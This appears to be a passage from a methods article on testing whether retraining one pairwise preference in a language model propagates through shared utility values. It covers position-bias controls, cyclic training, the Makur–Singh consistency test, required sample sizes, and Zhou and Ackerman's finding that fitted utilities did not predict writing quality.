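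Another control is to train the model to favour the letter "A" whatever the options are. Presenting pairs in both orders doesn't completely remove the effect of this habit. Suppose the model prefers the mug to the goldfish with log-odds of 1, a probability of 0.73, and training adds 2 to the log-odds of answering "A". The model now picks the mug 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. The average is 61%, or log-odds of 0.45, so the preference seems to have lost more than half its strength, although the model's values haven't changed. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the original value.

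The last control trains on a dense set of pairs, matching one option with dozens of partners, to show how much of a scale the training itself can create. If the ratio is much higher than after training with one partner, the extra consistency came from the training set.

### Teaching the model a cycle

We can also train the model on choices that no scale can produce, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the target for each preference is log-odds of 1, the targets sum to 3 around the cycle, whereas the log-odds from any scale sum to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that this sum sets a lower bound on the error of any model that gives each option a single score. In this example, the best-fitting scale gives the three options equal scores and misses every target by 1.

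Researchers have trained networks on cycles for a different purpose, to build better reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that developers can train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring ones. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four sets of cyclic comparisons. In one, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. They trained Gemma-2B-it, a small model from Google, to give each reply a single score, and it predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of the comparisons. A version that gave each reply a vector predicted 100% in all four sets. A single score can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the better results from that version were close to the ceiling of 67%.

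The single-score network failed because its design forced it to use a scale. A chatbot answering a forced choice reads both options together. Zhang and colleagues note that networks of this type can express cycles, although the order of the options affects their answers. A chatbot could therefore learn a cycle even if all its earlier choices came from one scale. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a reward model that can represent both a scale and cycles by adding a cyclic term to the difference between two scores. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, this model gave consistent but modest gains, such as 1.23% for a version built on Gemma-2B-it.

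People can also learn cycles, in a task psychologists call transverse patterning. Rickard and Grafman (1998), in *Losing Their Configural Mind*, gave four patients with amnesia this task and a control task that didn't require learning combinations of items. Even after extensive practice, the patients learned only the control task, while matched participants without amnesia easily learned both. This suggests that learning a cycle depends on an ability to remember combinations, which people can lose while still being able to learn simpler choices. It also means that a learner that succeeds on a cycle may still have a scale.

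Measuring how quickly the model learns the cycle, and how its other choices change, is more informative. In the toy model described earlier, each choice depends on the difference between two shared values plus a term for that pair. Shared values speed up learning of a consistent order, but their updates cancel around a cycle, because A's value rises when A is trained to beat B and falls when A is trained to lose to C. Only the pair terms can fit the cycle, so gradient descent learns it four times more slowly than an order among the same options.

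If A, B and C start out in that order, equally spaced, training also has to remove the old order. Changes in the shared values remove part of it, as A falls and C rises until each has moved three quarters of the way to B. The researcher can detect these changes by comparing A and C with options outside the cycle. A model that stored only separate answers would learn the cycle as fast as the order, and the outside comparisons wouldn't change.

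The table extends the calculation to other levels of the conjunctivity factor, which runs from 0 (purely shared values) to 1 (purely pair-specific answers).

| Conjunctivity factor | Propagation ratio for one trained pair | Speed of learning an order, relative to a cycle | How far A and C move towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | The model never learns the cycle | All the way |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 9.5 times as fast | 89% |
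| 1/3 (the toy model) | 0.67 | 4 times as fast | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.4 times as fast | 27% |
| 1 | 0 | Equally fast | Not at all |

The columns give three separate estimates of the same quantity, so a researcher can check them against one another. If the ratio is 0.67, the cycle should take about four times as many steps to learn as the order. If the model learns the cycle as easily as the order and its other choices don't change, that favours pair-specific rules, and the 0.67 probably has another cause, such as damage or a new persona.

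In the order, the log-odds of A over C should equal the sum of the log-odds of A over B and B over C, because an order with equal log-odds for all three pairs is partly cyclic. The predicted speeds assume fixed features, small steps and a squared-error loss, so a real model trained with cross-entropy would match them only roughly.

### Why a good refit is weak evidence

A simpler test, which refits the utilities after training and reports how well they predict held-out choices, can miss a local change almost completely. Suppose that, in a set of 500 options, only the answer about the kayak and the parrot changes, with a z-shift of 1.414. A refit that weights all pairs equally changes the gap between the two utilities by 2 × 1.414/500, or about 0.006. The fitted utilities would still rank the kayak above the parrot, and their accuracy would hardly change. Accuracy would also be high if the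 model had adopted a persona with its own consistent preferences.

A failure to propagate would also have little effect on the accuracy figure, because few held-out pairs contain a trained option. Zhou and Ackerman held out between 459 and 701 pairs per topic, from sets of 136 to 168 options. With 150 options, holding out 5% of the pairs would give about 559, of which only about 15 would share an option with a given trained pair. If the utilities mispredicted all 15, accuracy would fall by less than three percentage points.

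Even a perfect fit doesn't establish what the fitted scores represent. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies choosers who don't attend fully to every comparison and partly follow defaults. If the defaults themselves follow one ranking, the fitted scores include their effect and may reverse the order the chooser would give two options after deliberating. If attention varies from pair to pair, the choices generally won't fit one scale even when deliberation would produce one, so a poor fit isn't conclusive either.

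A formal hypothesis test is still better than an accuracy figure, because it checks whether the misfit is larger than chance would produce. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed one for any model in which the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between two utilities. They split the answers to each question into two halves, fit utilities to one half, and use the other half to estimate the squared distance between the real choice probabilities and the fitted ones. They set the threshold for a suspicious distance by simulating many sets of choices from such a model and taking the distance that only 5% of them exceed.

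When the test was applied to a public leaderboard of pairwise comparisons between language models, about 10% of random splits of the data exceeded the threshold for small groups of models, compared with about 60% for 21 models. A group of nine still fitted a Thurstone model reasonably well. A scale can therefore describe a small set of options well and a larger set badly, so a researcher should run the test on the same options before and after fine-tuning. If the choices already failed the test before training, a failure afterward would be weak evidence about the training's effect.

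Makur and Singh's test has three limitations. First, it assumes that noise has the same distribution for every option, so unequal variances of the kind that Mazeika and colleagues allow could make it reject a real shared scale. Second, if the researcher records the two presentation orders separately, a position habit also counts as a departure from the model. Third, the test becomes less sensitive to a change in a single pair as the set of options grows. For n options with k answers per pair, the smallest distance from the model that the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), while the distance that one changed pair adds shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 10 options to 500 makes the distance from one changed pair 50 times smaller but the detectable distance only about 7 times smaller. The test is therefore most useful on a small set that includes both trained options.

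A more direct approach is to analyse the shifts between the two measurements instead of the new choices. Singh and Davidov's split into a part that fits one scale and a cyclic part also works for these shifts. If training changes only one pair among 52 options, 2/52 of the squared change, or about 4%, fits a scale. All of the change fits if training revises the values of two options and the noise is equal. Uniform weakening of consistent preferences also fits a scale, so this measure doesn't replace the control for damage. The measure also needs precise data, because with 52 options about 96% of random measurement error falls into the cyclic part.

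### How many answers the test needs

If the true choice probability is near 50%, the share of 20 answers that favour one option has a standard error of √(0.25/20), or 0.112. Dividing this by the height of the normal curve at its centre, 0.399, gives a standard error of 0.28 for the z-gap. The propagation ratio's numerator combines four such z-gaps, because the researcher compares two linked pairs before and after training, so its standard error is 0.28 × √4, or 0.56.

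For a trained shift of 1.414, an error of 0.56 becomes an error of about 0.4 in the ratio, which is too large to learn anything from a single third option. Averaging over 50 third options reduces the 0.56 to 0.56/√50, or about 0.08, and the error in the ratio to about 0.06. This takes 4,000 answers, with each of 100 linked pairs asked 20 times before training and 20 times after. The same answers are also enough to compare 25 related third options with 25 unrelated ones. The error in each group's ratio is about 0.08, small enough to tell a ratio of 1 from a ratio of 0.

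The trained pair needs far more than 20 answers. Its shift is the denominator of every ratio, so averaging over the third options doesn't reduce an error in it. With 20 answers before training and 20 after, the error would be about 0.4 on a shift of 1.414, or more than a quarter. With 500 answers each time, it would be about 6%.

These figures get worse as choices approach certainty. If the true probability is 98%, the model gives the same answer all 20 times in two cases out of three, and the z-gap is then infinite. The researcher should therefore use third options on which the model is less decided. The model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, should also stay above zero. Zhou and Ackerman set it to zero when they measured preferences, which makes the answer to each version of a question essentially fixed. Those answers are enough to rank the options,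 but not to measure how strong a preference is.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. Random sampling errors are, but a quirk of one wording or one training run can affect all 50 third options at once, and adding more third options won't reduce that error. For a conclusion about the model in general, the number of trained pairs matters more than the number of answers, and each pair should be trained several times with different random seeds.

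Open-weight models avoid the sampling problem, because a researcher can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, as Buchanan and Foster did for investments. One pass through the network then replaces the 20 answers, and the z-gap stays finite even when the choice is nearly certain. The differences between wordings and training runs remain, and so does weakening. At the levels seen in retrained models, weakening could produce a false ratio of 0.2 to 0.4, which is several times the sampling error. Improving the controls will therefore improve the test more than collecting extra answers will.

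### Whether a shift reaches beyond the questionnaire

Even if the test succeeds and the parrot's new value shows up in every forced choice, the model might treat parrots no differently in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment with sponsored writing competitions is the closest available evidence, although they didn't retrain their models.

The seven models include GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted their choices on four topics with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. For each comparison, Zhou and Ackerman took one outcome from the top third of a model's own ranking and one from the bottom third, and offered each as the prize in otherwise identical prompts. A panel of three language models compared the two resulting pieces of work in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes.

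The preferred outcome had an overall win rate of 51.2% across 8,400 comparisons, not counting ties (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The rate was 50.2% for essays, 53.8% for grant abstracts, 52.7% for incident reports and 47.9% for translations, and none of these was distinguishable from chance. The preferred outcome had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A larger gap in utility didn't reliably raise the win rate, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

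The tasks were sensitive enough to show an effect. Telling the models to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and calling a model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. The models also responded to some outcomes. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' work beat work done with no promised outcome only 40.5% of the time. That rules out the simplest explanation, that the models ignored the sentence about the sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that the models' developers had probably trained them to avoid, so the worse work may reflect that training.

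The null result is fairly strong for these tasks, but more than half of the comparisons between high- and low-utility outcomes were ties, and the study didn't include the latest frontier models. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that a model's preferences motivate it.

This doesn't count against a shared scale for choices, because the values behind a model's choices may not affect its writing. Retraining one pair could change the linked pairs consistently without changing the quality of the model's essays. A propagation ratio of 1 would show that the model's stated choices depend on common values, but not that the model would work harder for outcomes it prefers.

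For the same reason, writing quality is a poor way to check how far a retrained preference spreads. If utilities had no effect on quality before training, finding no effect afterward is not evidence that the preference failed to spread. The researcher should use behaviour that the original preferences did predict. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Donation advice would therefore be a natural follow-up test. After training has raised one charity above another in forced choices, the researcher can ask open-ended questions about where to give and see whether the recommendations change.

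A smaller step would be to ask the model to rate each option separately, from 0 to 100. A rule about choosing between the kayak and the parrot wouldn't apply when the prompt mentions only the parrot. If training on that one pair raises the parrot's rating or lowers the kayak's, and leaves the other ratings unchanged, it has probably changed how the model evaluates the option itself.
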